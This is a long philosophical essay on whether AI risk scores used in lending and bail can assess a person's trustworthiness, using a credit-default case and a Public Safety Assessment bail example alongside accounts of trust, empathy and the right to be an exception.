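# Can AI judge whether a person is trustworthy, and what should be left to human empathy?

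## What it means to forecast behaviour, to trust and to empathise

Lenders, courts and public agencies regularly decide whether to rely on people they do not know. A bank lends money without knowing whether the borrower will repay it, and a judge releases a defendant before trial without knowing whether he will come back for his hearing. Many of these institutions now consult a statistical forecast before they decide. The forecast is an estimate, based on records about other people, of how likely a particular person is to repay, appear in court or stay out of trouble. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much an institution can learn about a person's trustworthiness from such a forecast, and whether a human being should keep a say in the decision.

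*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) retells a letter that a woman who gave only her initials, GH, sent to a *Guardian* advice column in 2020. In 2016 she had missed three payments on her student overdraft, and her bank registered a default on her credit file. At the time she was in an abusive and controlling relationship and had no money of her own, because her maternity pay went straight to her partner. She learned of the default when she left him and immediately began repaying £60 a month, but her credit score stayed low and kept her from buying a home. In a case like hers, the lender decides whether to lend based on a forecast of whether the applicant will repay. Lending to GH would have carried some risk for the lender, but it would have let her buy a house. Instead, she and her son stayed in expensive rented housing that did not suit them.

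The other case is an invented bail hearing that uses a real tool. A 21-year-old man, arrested for shoplifting but not convicted, stands before a judge in an American county. The judge can release him, perhaps on conditions, or keep him in jail until his trial. The judge also has his scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, forecasts whether a released defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. Releasing him leaves the public with the risk, but detaining him means jailing someone whom the trial may clear. American law leans towards release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research cites the Supreme Court's statement that "liberty is the norm", and adds that most people released before trial attend their hearings and stay within the law.

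### How a risk score is made

A risk score starts from old cases with known endings: loans that borrowers did or did not repay, defendants who did or did not return. Analysts list a set of features for each person, such as age or earlier missed payments, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best link those features to the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, call this predictive optimization. They set it apart from an older kind of automation, in which officials wrote the rules themselves (who qualifies for a benefit, say) and software only applied them. A common procedure is logistic regression, which has the form

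log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, such as a missed hearing, each x is a recorded feature, and each b is the weight the procedure gives that feature. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, which is odds of 1 to 4. If defendants with a pending charge have twice the odds of otherwise similar defendants, a pending charge raises his odds to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. The institution then picks a threshold, the level of forecast risk above which it refuses people. Data alone can't determine this threshold, because it depends on which mistakes the institution would rather make.

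The PSA is a simplified version of such an equation. Its developers started with hundreds of candidate factors and kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). The weights appear to come from a logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Anyone with the defendant's record and the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) can work out the scores by hand. Suppose the man in the invented hearing has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and one missed court date in the past two years. A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

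| Factor | His record | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | One misdemeanor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | None | 0 | – | – |
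| Earlier sentence to incarceration | None | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Score on the 1–6 scale** | | **4** | **5** | **2 (no violence flag)** |

Without the missed hearing he would score 3 and 4 on the first two scales, where he now scores 4 and 5. Being two years older would also lower his new-arrest score to 4, because the points for youth stop at 23. Once a failure to appear is recorded, it adds the same points whether he was in hospital or out for the night. His reason can still matter before then, because the PSA counts an absence as a failure to appear only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar, and a court that accepted his explanation might not have issued one.

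Each jurisdiction draws up a table, the release conditions matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release. The judge still decides the case and may depart from the matrix. Researchers call this an override.

Most tools that courts use are more like the PSA than modern machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools in use around the world rely on old actuarial techniques, the kind of statistics that insurers use. They could identify only one deployed system built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. COMPAS, a commercial tool at the centre of a long public argument about racial bias, seems to behave much like a weighted sum. Much of the evidence about "AI" in courtrooms therefore concerns formulas that add up a few factors, and it may not apply to systems that read text or interview applicants.

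### Wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and the missing records

An institution that acts on a forecast can make a wrongful refusal, denying an opportunity to someone who would have kept the commitment, or a wrongful grant, giving the opportunity to someone who then breaks the commitment. GH suffered a wrongful refusal if she would have kept up her payments.

Technical papers usually use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, so readers need to check which outcome each paper counts as a positive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count a new offence as the positive, so their false positive is a person whom a judge jails but who would not have committed one, which is a wrongful refusal. An analyst predicting repayment may count repayment as the positive. A false positive is then a borrower who looked likely to repay but defaulted, which is a wrongful grant. A low false positive rate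 can therefore mean few wrongful refusals in one paper and few wrongful grants in another.

Wrongful refusals leave almost no trace, whereas a wrongful grant shows up when the borrower defaults or the defendant misses his hearing. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) miss court, and jails the other 40, so nobody can observe whether they would have come back. If the judge chose whom to detain more or less at random, about 8 of the 40 would have missed court, and the judge wrongly refused 32. If the judge noticed real warning signs that the score leaves out, perhaps 24 would have missed court, and the judge wrongly refused 16. If the judge reacted to a misleading sign, such as a nervous manner that in fact goes with reliability, perhaps only 4 would have missed court, and the judge wrongly refused 36. In all three cases, the court's files show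 the same 60 releases and 12 missed hearings.

This is the selective labels problem. It hides mistaken refusals and also affects the score, because analysts learn from old cases that record outcomes only for people someone chose to trust. In the example, the true rate across all 100 defendants could be 16%, 20% or 36%, but the records would show 20% in each case. An easy correction is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded features. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this fails whenever judges act on information missing from the records. A better correction uses courts that assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can see how defendants behaved after a lenient judge released them when a strict one would have jailed them. Researchers still have to guess about defendants whom every judge detains.

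Recorded outcomes are also imperfect. Arrests are an inexact measure of crime because many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police spend their time. Missed hearings are a more reliable measure, since the court itself records them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Forecasting is narrower than trusting, at least as most philosophers understand trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trusting someone requires being open to betrayal, thinking well of them in some respect, and being optimistic about their competence. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires expecting them to have a particular kind of motive.

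The social scientist Diego Gambetta gave a much simpler account of trust. For him, to trust someone is to assign a certain probability to them doing a particular thing, and a person is trustworthy if that probability is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If he is right, a good risk score contains nearly everything a lender or judge could want to know about trustworthiness.

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article published in 2012, the philosopher Karen Jones argues that the probability account lumps together everyone who gets the job done, whether out of fear, habit, vanity or decency, and so picks out no trait that anyone could explain or encourage. For Jones, we count on someone when we build into our plans an expectation that would leave us worse off if it proved false. To be trustworthy towards a particular person in a particular area of life, someone must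 be competent in that area and disposed to treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Jones tests possible motives by removing the incentive. Someone who keeps a promise only for fear of retaliation will stop once the threat has gone, and so was never responding to the other person's dependence. A defendant who returns to court solely to avoid a warrant is, in Jones's terms, reliable but not trustworthy. His motive makes no difference to the court's timetable, which is one reason to doubt that courts need the richer concept for every purpose.

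For Jones, a compelling reason is weighty, but a weightier one can override it. Trustworthy people therefore either do what others count on them to do or have "some excusing explanation" for not doing it. She concedes that this makes trustworthiness hard to assess, because people can invent excuses and observers can dismiss real ones.

In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A person can fall short by not following through or by promising too much in the first place, so a trustworthy person will sometimes refuse a request. According to the University of St Andrews' summary of the book, Hawley also holds that people in difficult personal circumstances face greater obstacles to being trustworthy. This matters for lending and bail, where many of the people being assessed have little money and little control over their schedules.

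On either account, a broken commitment is evidence about someone's character, but it can mislead. Circumstances can make a person blameless for breaking a commitment, as they arguably did for GH, who was controlled by an abusive partner. D'Cruz and colleagues use such cases to argue that forecasting behaviour and assessing trustworthiness are different tasks.

### Empathy

They also claim that recognising an excuse takes empathy, a word with many definitions. The one they and their critics can most usefully share is narrow. Amy Coplan, in *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011), describes empathy as an imaginative process in which one person simulates another's state of mind while staying clear about who is who. Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, break her account into conditions that must all hold:

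- **Affective matching.** The observer shares the other person's feeling to some degree.
- **Other-oriented perspective taking.** The observer imagines the situation as that person, with that person's history and beliefs. Imagining how one would feel oneself in the same spot does not qualify, and Coplan calls it "pseudo-empathy".
- **Self-other differentiation.** The observer keeps hold of their own identity and their own moral commitments throughout.

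GH's letter shows how these conditions distinguish empathy from similar responses. A reader who finishes it in a low mood, without connecting the mood to GH, has experienced emotional contagion, which also spreads panic through a crowd. A reader who feels sorry for her and wants somebody to help has sympathy, which does not require sharing her feelings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* explains. A reader who thinks "I would have opened my own bank account" has imagined himself in her place, and may judge her harshly as a result. Empathy means working out how the missed payments looked to a pregnant woman whose partner controlled her money, and feeling some of her fear.

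Because the observer keeps their own standpoint, empathy does not commit them to saying yes. Kidder and colleagues accept that someone who tries to empathise will sometimes conclude that the other person is merely making excuses. Other writers define empathy more loosely, and some treat shared feeling and perspective taking as separate capacities. The choice of definition matters for AI because a language model might describe GH's point of view very well but still lack empathy, by Coplan's definition, if it felt nothing.

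### Four questions about a score

People arguing about risk scores often mix up several questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three of them and stress that answering one does not settle the others.

Researchers judge a forecasting tool by whether people with higher risk scores reoffend more often than people with lower ones, and whether about 10 in every 100 people given a 10% risk reoffend. The share of correct forecasts is a poor guide. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no new offence" is right more than 95% of the time, but it is useless because it gives everyone the same forecast.

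It is difficult to test whether a tool forecasts behaviour better than a judge, because judges hand down decisions rather than forecasts. At sentencing, for example, a judge may jail a low-risk offender because the crime deserves punishment. Judges see the same record as the tool and also things outside it, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Some of this helps to predict behaviour, but the rest is noise, and the judge may also be tired.

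*Do people decide better when they have the tool?* An accurate score has no effect if judges ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it when their own judgement would have been better. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the score.

Forecasting studies leave out a fourth question, which is whether the person was judged fairly. Much research covers fairness between groups, such as whether a tool makes more mistakes about black defendants than about white ones. A tool could pass every such test and still treat an individual badly. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a highly skilled driver whose insurer charges him more because red sports cars like his have more accidents. The insurer's forecast may be sound for owners of such cars in general, but he can still object that it ignores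 how he drives. Kidder and colleagues discuss this kind of claim as a right to be an exception, meaning a right to have decision-makers seriously consider the possibility that a data-driven rule does not fit one's case.

More data might satisfy the driver, since his skill presumably does predict fewer accidents. Other complaints are about what a person is able to say during the process. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe an automated system that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. Its form had a field for foot problems, and because one applicant was an amputee, an assessor entered that the applicant had none.

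## The argument that judging trustworthiness takes empathy

A better form would have helped the amputee whom the assessor recorded as having no foot problems. D'Cruz and colleagues doubt that better forms or more data can resolve every complaint of this kind. They grant that a lender with enough data might learn that payments missed during an abusive relationship do not predict payments missed after it. But they argue that the software would process this as one more pattern and would still have no way to represent that GH was blameless.

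1. Whether a person is trustworthy depends on her reasons as well as on what she did.
2. Some reasons excuse a broken commitment, so that breaking it does not count against her.
3. Recognising an excuse takes moral judgement, which here includes being able to take up the other person's perspective.
4. Existing AI systems cannot take up anyone's perspective, however well they forecast.
5. Decisions about loans, bail and similar opportunities are judgements of trustworthiness, or at least the people affected will understand them that way.

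They conclude that a being capable of empathy should take part in these decisions, though not necessarily alone. They accept that software will often forecast better than people.

### Two airport pickups and a credit file

Two invented stories support the idea that a person's conduct does not always show whether they are trustworthy. In one, a traveller is counting on a friend to collect him from the airport, but the friend never appears. The traveller later learns that the friend's partner had a severe allergic reaction and needed to get to hospital, and that there was no time to send a warning. The friend broke his commitment without showing himself to be untrustworthy. D'Cruz and colleagues add that if he had left his partner and driven to the airport, the traveller could never have trusted him with anything important again.

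In the other story, the friend does turn up, but only because a radio programme that morning mentioned airports and reminded him. He had not taken enough care to remember on his own. A traveller who found this out would have no reason to trust him more in future.

The stories give good reason to think that a single kept or broken promise is poor evidence about someone unless we know why they kept or broke it. They give less reason to distinguish judging trustworthiness from forecasting, because a forecaster who knew the same facts would reach much the same conclusions. Severe allergic reactions are rare, so the first friend will probably come next time, while the second may well forget.

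Anna Tims, who answered GH's letter in the *Guardian*, called a credit score a "blunt instrument" that records a default without the circumstances. D'Cruz and colleagues compare GH with a football fan. If people in Tottenham, in north London, repaid their loans more reliably when the local club, Spurs, was winning, a run of defeats would help to predict a missed payment, but nobody would accept it as an excuse. The abuse excuses GH whether or not it helps to predict anything. The facts that excuse people may overlap with those that improve forecasts, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same.

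The argument has trouble with lending's equivalent of the lucky friend, a borrower whose record is spotless because his parents quietly covered every payment he forgot. If lenders ought to judge trustworthiness, they should presumably investigate good records as well as bad ones and mark this man down, but hardly anyone asks for that. Most people would recognise a narrower demand, that an institution should not hold a failure against someone who was not to blame for it.

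### Why an excuse carries no weight in a forecast

The philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude and blame, which people have to the good or ill will they see in each other's conduct. If a stranger treads on someone's foot, resentment is natural, but it stops being appropriate once it turns out that someone else pushed the stranger, even though the foot hurts just as much. An excuse shows that an action did not express the attitude it seemed to. D'Cruz and colleagues apply this to GH, whom it would be inappropriate to blame because her missed payments do not reveal any lack of conscientiousness.

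A statistical forecast involves no step at which blame could be appropriate or inappropriate. To see this, take the logistic regression described earlier and give it two features, one for any earlier default and one for a default that happened while a partner controlled the borrower's money:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × (earlier default) + b₂ × (default under a partner's control)

Suppose 30% of ordinary defaulters miss payments again (odds of 3 to 7). If the rate is also 30% among people who defaulted under a partner's control, b₂ is zero and the model treats GH like every other defaulter. If the rate among them is only 10% (odds of 1 to 9), b₂ is about −1.35 and the model lowers her predicted risk. But the model uses the abuse only as a predictor, and a winning run for Spurs could lead to the same adjustment if the data supported it.

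D'Cruz and colleagues extend the point to software that reasons about causes. Such a program might work out that GH would have paid if she had controlled her own money. This would explain the default better, but the program would still have no way to tell that this explanation excuses her and that the football results would not.

This is correct for a system that developers train only to predict repayment, but they could choose a different target. They could train a system on people's verdicts about which excuses are good, or give GH's letter to a language model and ask whether she was to blame. D'Cruz and colleagues would presumably answer that such a system only reproduces human verdicts. That is a different objection from saying that the system does not take excuses into account, and it needs a separate defence.

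### The right to be an exception

A person can have grounds to complain about a rule even if nobody can show that it got her case wrong. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that developers train and test models on averages, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is right about a particular applicant. Some applicants will be exceptions through no fault of their own, because the data may contain few people like them, the model may be too simple, or the model may come from a different place or population. In GH's case, the file was missing the fact that mattered. Human lenders also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones, so an applicant rejected by one lender may be accepted by another, whereas a scoring rule that many lenders use can lead all of them to reject her.

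Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits the person it is about to harm. How much care this requires depends on how serious the harm would be. The decision-maker must also consider how well the rule accounts for the person's own circumstances, which they call individualization, and how much uncertainty remains. Adding detail can leave too few cases for comparison. A medical model can compare a patient with many others of her age, height and weight, but if it also matches her height and weight in every earlier year of her life, it may find almost none. Other uncertainty cannot be removed because it concerns things that have not happened yet. Their extreme example is a proposal to confine a newborn for life because of a forecast that he will commit murder, which would be unjustified even if the forecast used every fact available at birth.

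Under this right, the judge at the 21-year-old's bail hearing would start from the possibility that his scores do not fit him, and would jail him only if she were confident enough that they do. He would not have to prove that he would have come back to court, which no detained defendant can prove. Cen and Raghavan stress that violating the right is different from making a mistake. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even though it would sometimes reach the correct sentence, while a careful decision can turn out badly without violating it.

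A person also can't win just by claiming to be an exception. Cen and Raghavan sketch a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person must first show that the decision-maker neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision-maker can answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person can then propose a workable alternative.

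Respecting a person's right to be an exception does not require empathy. Software could do it if it took in enough about each person and recommended harm only when the forecast was certain enough. A lender might respect GH's right by giving little weight to a single old default, without anyone learning about her partner. But D'Cruz and colleagues argue that even if people have this right, respecting it is not enough, because we cannot leave it to software to decide whether someone's circumstances excuse her.

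Cen and Raghavan find a precedent in a U.S. Supreme Court death-penalty case, *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). James Tyrone Woodson's story has something in common with GH's. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he sat in a car during a robbery and murder, and maintained that he had helped only under threat. North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, so the jury could not consider the threat or his minor part in the crime. The Supreme Court ruled against the state five to four, according to Ballotpedia's *Woodson et al. v. North Carolina*. Cen and Raghavan quote the ruling that a death sentence requires consideration of "the character and record of the individual offender" and of the circumstances of the offence. The ruling spared Woodson and 120 other prisoners, and he left prison in 1993.

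The parallel with lending and bail is imperfect because Woodson faced punishment for something he had done, whereas a lender or bail judge acts on what somebody may do. It is plainly unjust for a state to execute a man who does not deserve it, but that does not mean a bank owes GH a loan because she did not deserve her bad record. The Court also relied on the fact that an execution cannot be undone. *Woodson* therefore gives good support for considering people's circumstances when the stakes are grave, but much weaker support for doing so over an overdraft. Cen and Raghavan can accept this, since they think more care is required when the possible harm is greater. The Court demanded that jurors be free to consider the threat against Woodson, which they could do without feeling any of his fear.

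### Correlation, theory and empathy

Kidder and colleagues try to connect the right to be an exception with empathy. They start from the plea of someone who feels misjudged: "Try to see things from my point of view!" In their view, refusing even to try dishonours the person who asks, whatever the verdict.

They then describe three methods of working out what is going on in another person's mind. With correlational prediction, a lender would compare GH with earlier borrowers who had similar records. With theory-based assessment, he would apply general beliefs about why people act as they do, such as the belief that a woman without access to her own pay will miss payments even if she intends to make them. With empathy, he would simulate GH's situation, using his own mind as the model. Kidder and colleagues do not rank the methods, and they accept that each can be accurate. People can combine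 all three, but they say language models have only correlational prediction.

Kidder and colleagues argue that even if all three can be accurate, it matters which one a lender uses. Their example is much like the coin toss. A lender decides on a loan by picking 0 (no) or 1 (yes) at random, and happens to approve an applicant whose exceptional circumstances warranted approval. Although she got the loan, the lender has not honoured her right to be an exception, because her circumstances played no part in the decision.

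This argument convincingly shows that facts about the person have to help cause the decision. But a language model that reads GH's letter and changes its recommendation because of what she wrote would meet that requirement, and Kidder and colleagues agree that such models are far from random. They gave GPT-4 the case of a job applicant who had a gap in his employment because he had been caring for a dying parent, and it leaned towards reconsidering him.

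They argue that something is still missing because a language model is limited to historical data and to assessment "on paper", whereas a human judge can attend to the person directly. I find the contrast less sharp than they do.

A model's general patterns come from other people, but GH wrote the letter it would assess. A loan officer's sense of what people are like also comes from other people he has known. Tims had only the letter to go on. The contrast between software and human judgment is stronger when the decision-maker meets the person, as at a bail hearing, but the meeting matters only if the judge learns something true from it. Kidder and colleagues wrote in January 2024 about models up to GPT-4, so experiments with newer models are a better guide to what software can do with an excuse.

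Kidder and colleagues leave open whether empathy has value in itself or only as a way of gathering evidence. We can imagine two reviewers who always reach the same verdicts for the same stated reasons, though only one of them empathises. An applicant who goes to the one who doesn't empathise loses something if empathy has value in itself, even if she is correctly refused. She loses nothing if empathy is only a way of gathering evidence, and software that matched the reviewers' verdicts would then do equally well.

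Kidder and colleagues lean towards the second view, because trying to understand someone is a way of showing care and respect. This is easy to believe of a friend and fairly easy to believe of a juror, but harder to believe of an official whom the applicant never meets and whose efforts she will never hear about. An institution also cannot show this care and respect just by employing a clerk, because a clerk who gets through sixty files an hour is not making the effort that Kidder and colleagues value.

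### How much of the work empathy does

The most doubtful step in the argument is probably the claim that recognising an excuse takes empathy. Tims needed to know that GH's maternity pay went straight to her partner, and to accept the principle that people are not to blame for missing payments they could not afford to make. The letter supplied the fact, and a reader can hold the principle without sharing GH's feelings. Tims's reply was warm, but warmth is as much a sign of sympathy as of empathy in Coplan's demanding sense. The credit file's first defect was that it did not record where the maternity pay went.

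Kidder, in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, concedes that empathy is not the only way to understand people's motives, but thinks it is an especially powerful one. He asks readers to imagine a lender who tries to imagine an applicant's attitude towards him but feels nothing. This lender will be less inclined to trust the applicant than one who can simulate her respect and good will. The example plausibly describes how people come to trust each other, but it does not show that they trust the right people. Kidder himself points out that a con artist can use empathy to manipulate others, and that biased empathy would lead to biased trust.

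Even if these doubts are justified, empathy may still prompt someone to ask the right question. A reader who pictures a woman about to give birth, with debts and no money, will wonder where her income went, while an official who sees three missed payments may not. Empathy may also help with excuses that are a matter of degree. For example, it is hard to judge from a list of facts how much pressure a partner has to apply before it becomes unreasonable to expect someone to resist, and imagining the situation from the inside could well help. How useful empathy is for finding and weighing excuses depends on how accurately people imagine other people's situations.

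### Whether a refusal is a verdict on character

D'Cruz and colleagues sometimes treat decisions about credit and bail as assessments of trustworthiness, and sometimes as forecasts that people will naturally interpret as assessments of their trustworthiness. A bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant earns too little is not judging her character. If the bank's refusal of GH was likewise only a forecast, then the bank never tried to judge her trustworthiness and cannot have judged it badly. She would still have felt insulted, but a letter that explained the decision properly might have dealt with that without changing how the bank made the decision.

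However, an institution does not fully control what its decisions mean. A default marker records a broken promise. A bank that uses the marker partly as a sign of how seriously people treat their debts can hardly claim to have no view of the borrower's character. Bail falls somewhere in between. The legal question is what a defendant will do, but a judge who detains him for fear that he will flee is also telling him publicly that the court cannot rely on him.

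The argument therefore applies most clearly where the decision-maker has to assess character, such as when a parole board considers whether a prisoner is sincerely sorry. It applies least where a lender adjusts an interest rate to someone's income. Past defaults and missed hearings fall in between, because an institution can treat them either as evidence of what the person is like or only as statistical predictors.

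### When the person is blameless and the risk is real

GH's case is easier than many because her excuse and her prospects both supported trusting her. She had left her partner and was already repaying the debt. A woman who still lives with such a partner is just as blameless for her missed payments, but she will probably miss more.

Suppose a loan earns the lender £100 if the borrower repays and costs £600 if she does not. The lender breaks even when the risk of default is about 14%. At a risk of 30%, the lender loses £110 on the average loan (70% of £100, minus 30% of £600). Deciding that the woman is completely trustworthy does not change this figure. Someone has to bear the loss, and she may end up with another debt she cannot pay.

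D'Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accurate forecasting and empathy, but they do not say how much accuracy an institution should give up. A variation on their airport story suggests part of an answer. If the friend's partner had a medical emergency every week, the traveller could trust the friend entirely and still book a taxi. Similarly, a lender can decline to rely on someone without holding anything against her. It could tell her that, keep the refusal off her record, and reconsider once she has a bank account her partner cannot access. If a government wants people in her position to have credit anyway, it can guarantee the loans so the most sympathetic lender does not bear the cost.

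In keeping with this approach, D'Cruz and colleagues propose that institutions use forecasts to find out which kinds of help enable people to do what others count on them to do. Their examples are taxi vouchers for people who depend on unreliable public transport and text reminders of court dates for people with chaotic lives. An institution can offer either without judging anyone's character.

### Writing the excuses down

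D'Cruz and colleagues consider an amnesty under which victims of documented domestic abuse would have the resulting marks removed from their credit reports. They reply that somebody with moral judgement still has to decide that the rule should exist. This is true, but people can make that decision once for thousands of borrowers, so it does not show that a human has to look at each file. A written rule also treats two women with the same history alike, and neither has to write a moving letter or hope for a sympathetic reader.

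Rules fail people whose excuses nobody foresaw and people who cannot document an excuse the rules recognise. A woman whose partner controlled her money and her post may have no paperwork to prove it. The Supreme Court dealt with unforeseen excuses in the cases around *Woodson*. On the same day as that ruling, it upheld death-penalty laws that gave juries standards to guide their discretion. Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, it struck down a law that stopped sentencers from considering mitigating factors outside a limited set. The Court accepted written guidance but insisted that a defendant could raise something the guidance had left out. A lender could do the same, with an automatic amnesty for familiar excuses and a human reviewer for the rest.

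*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and states, instead proposes restricting the facts that a forecast may use. One of its examples is the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that doctors use to estimate whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. A female patient scores points if someone sexually abused her before adolescence. Doctors have used high scores as a reason to withdraw pain treatment, so some women lose treatment partly because of what others did to them. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the chapter argues that institutions should give people a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing well. A forecast about what someone will do should therefore rest only on her own past actions, and only if she had enough opportunity to find out what they could lead to. If a tool breaks this condition, the chapter argues, people should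 give its scores no weight at all, rather than just a little less.

This principle would help GH because she had no real chance to make the payments, and nobody would need to share her feelings to apply it. Somebody would still have to find out that she had no real chance, which a list of missed payments does not show. The principle is also very restrictive if taken literally. A court could not use the PSA's new-arrest score, because the score depends partly on age and being 21 is not an action.

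### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy works like a spotlight. In a passage that D'Cruz and colleagues quote, he calls it "innumerate and myopic" because it focuses on individuals and is insensitive to statistics, costs and effects on larger groups. Other psychologists have found that people empathise more readily with members of their own group.

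D'Cruz and colleagues reply that empathy's spotlight, though a bad guide to distributing disaster relief, is a good guide to judging one person's trustworthiness. To judge whether GH was to blame, a fair observer needs to see the details of her case, and the number of other borrowers is irrelevant.

That reply answers the part of Bloom's objection about numbers, as long as the only question is blame. Lenders and judges also have to decide what to do. A lender with a fixed budget that makes an exception for GH may have to turn away an applicant who never wrote to a newspaper. If a judge releases a defendant who then robs someone, the judge had no chance to empathise with the victim, who was not at the hearing. Empathy's spotlight may therefore be better suited to judging whether a person has an excuse than to making the final decision, for which it may be a rather poor guide.

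The reply does not deal with bias between groups. A loan officer who empathises more easily with people like himself will find more excuses for them, so two equally blameless applicants will get different answers. D'Cruz and colleagues admit that empathy has this weakness, and Kidder and colleagues add that it can make people too ready to excuse. They propose combining empathy with the other methods. Whether that works depends on how large the bias is in practice, which experiments would need to measure.

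### Statistical competence and the trustworthy judge

Defendants also have an interest in judges who estimate risk well. Morin-Martel (2023), in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, applies Jones's definition of trustworthiness to the judge. A defendant counts on the judge to assess his case fairly and not to jail him without good reason. To be trustworthy towards him, she has to be competent at this as well as willing. Morin-Martel argues that a judge who rolled dice to decide whom to release would be untrustworthy even towards the defendants she released. He uses this example to show that a judge must be consistently good at applying the right legal standards, whereas Kidder and colleagues use a random decision to show that a person's circumstances must play a part in the outcome.

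He doubts that unaided judges are good enough at estimating risk. People tend to give too little weight to statistics and too much to vivid details, such as a defendant who avoids eye contact. His main evidence that software could help is Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions in New York City, in which an algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did.

Morin-Martel proposes a "judge assistance system". The hearing takes place as usual, with arguments from both sides, and the software issues a warning only if the judge's decision conflicts sharply with its risk estimate, because she is about to release someone with a very high risk or detain someone with a very low one. She then reconsiders, but the decision remains hers, and she can weigh what detention would do to the defendant's life, which the software does not estimate. Morin-Martel adds that a judge who accepts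 such help is honest about the limits of her competence, which Jones counts as part of a richer kind of trustworthiness. He compares her to an eye surgeon, whom few patients would trust if she refused to use technology that reduces human error.

One objection is that a judge should not rely on software she does not understand. Morin-Martel answers that judges already rely on DNA analysis and expert witnesses without fully understanding them. He concedes that lawyers can cross-examine an expert but can hardly do the same to an algorithm, and he wants courts to audit the software frequently.

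His proposal is compatible with most of what D'Cruz and colleagues want, since a human hears the defendant and makes the decision. It runs into difficulty when a defendant has a good excuse. Suppose a man missed several hearings because he was seriously ill, and the court issued warrants before anyone knew. The judge believes him and decides to release him, but the software has a record only of the missed hearings, so it issues a warning. The warning looks the same whether the judge has learned something important that the software lacks or has fallen for a good story. If she gives way, the man loses the benefit of being heard, but if she routinely ignores such warnings, the software cannot correct her when she is wrong. Morin-Martel recognises that his system could lead judges to give less weight to what persuasive defendants tell them, which might be disrespectful. It could also restrain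 a judge whose low opinion of a defendant comes from prejudice, and he leaves open whether the system as a whole would treat defendants with respect.

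## What it costs to refuse people who would have kept their word

A judge or lender who estimates risk well still has to decide how much risk to accept. For a lender that cares only about profit, this depends on what it gains from a good loan and loses on a bad one. Let G be the gain if the borrower repays, L the loss if she defaults, and p the forecast probability of default. The average profit on a loan is

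(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only if p is below G / (G + L), so that fraction is the lender's threshold.

Suppose G is £1,000 and L is £4,000. The threshold is then 20%, so if 1,000 applicants each have a 25% risk of default, the lender refuses them all. Had it lent to them, 750 would have repaid, earning it £750,000, and 250 would have defaulted, costing it £1 million. The refusals save the lender £250,000, but 750 of them are wrongful, even though the forecast is accurate and the lender has done its sums correctly.

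A stricter threshold can increase the share of refused people who would have kept their word. A court that considered a missed hearing nine times as bad as an unnecessary detention would detain defendants whose risk of missing a hearing was above 10%. Among defendants just above that threshold, almost nine in ten would have come back.

Better information can reduce wrongful refusals without any change to the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are a mixture of 500 people with a 10% risk and 500 with a 40% risk, and the lender can use some additional fact to distinguish them. The lender can then lend to the safer 500, of whom 450 will repay, and make £250,000. A letter like GH's might contain such a fact, but so might a bank statement.

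### Why mistaken distrust tends to last

Even an accurate forecast leads institutions to refuse the 750. *Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023) argues that institutions also underestimate the harm done by inaccurate forecasts. It calls software "distrustful" if its developers have tuned it to avoid wrongful grants even if that means more wrongful refusals. The paper uses the word because the people affected will reasonably attribute distrust to whoever built or deployed the software, not because the software itself has attitudes.

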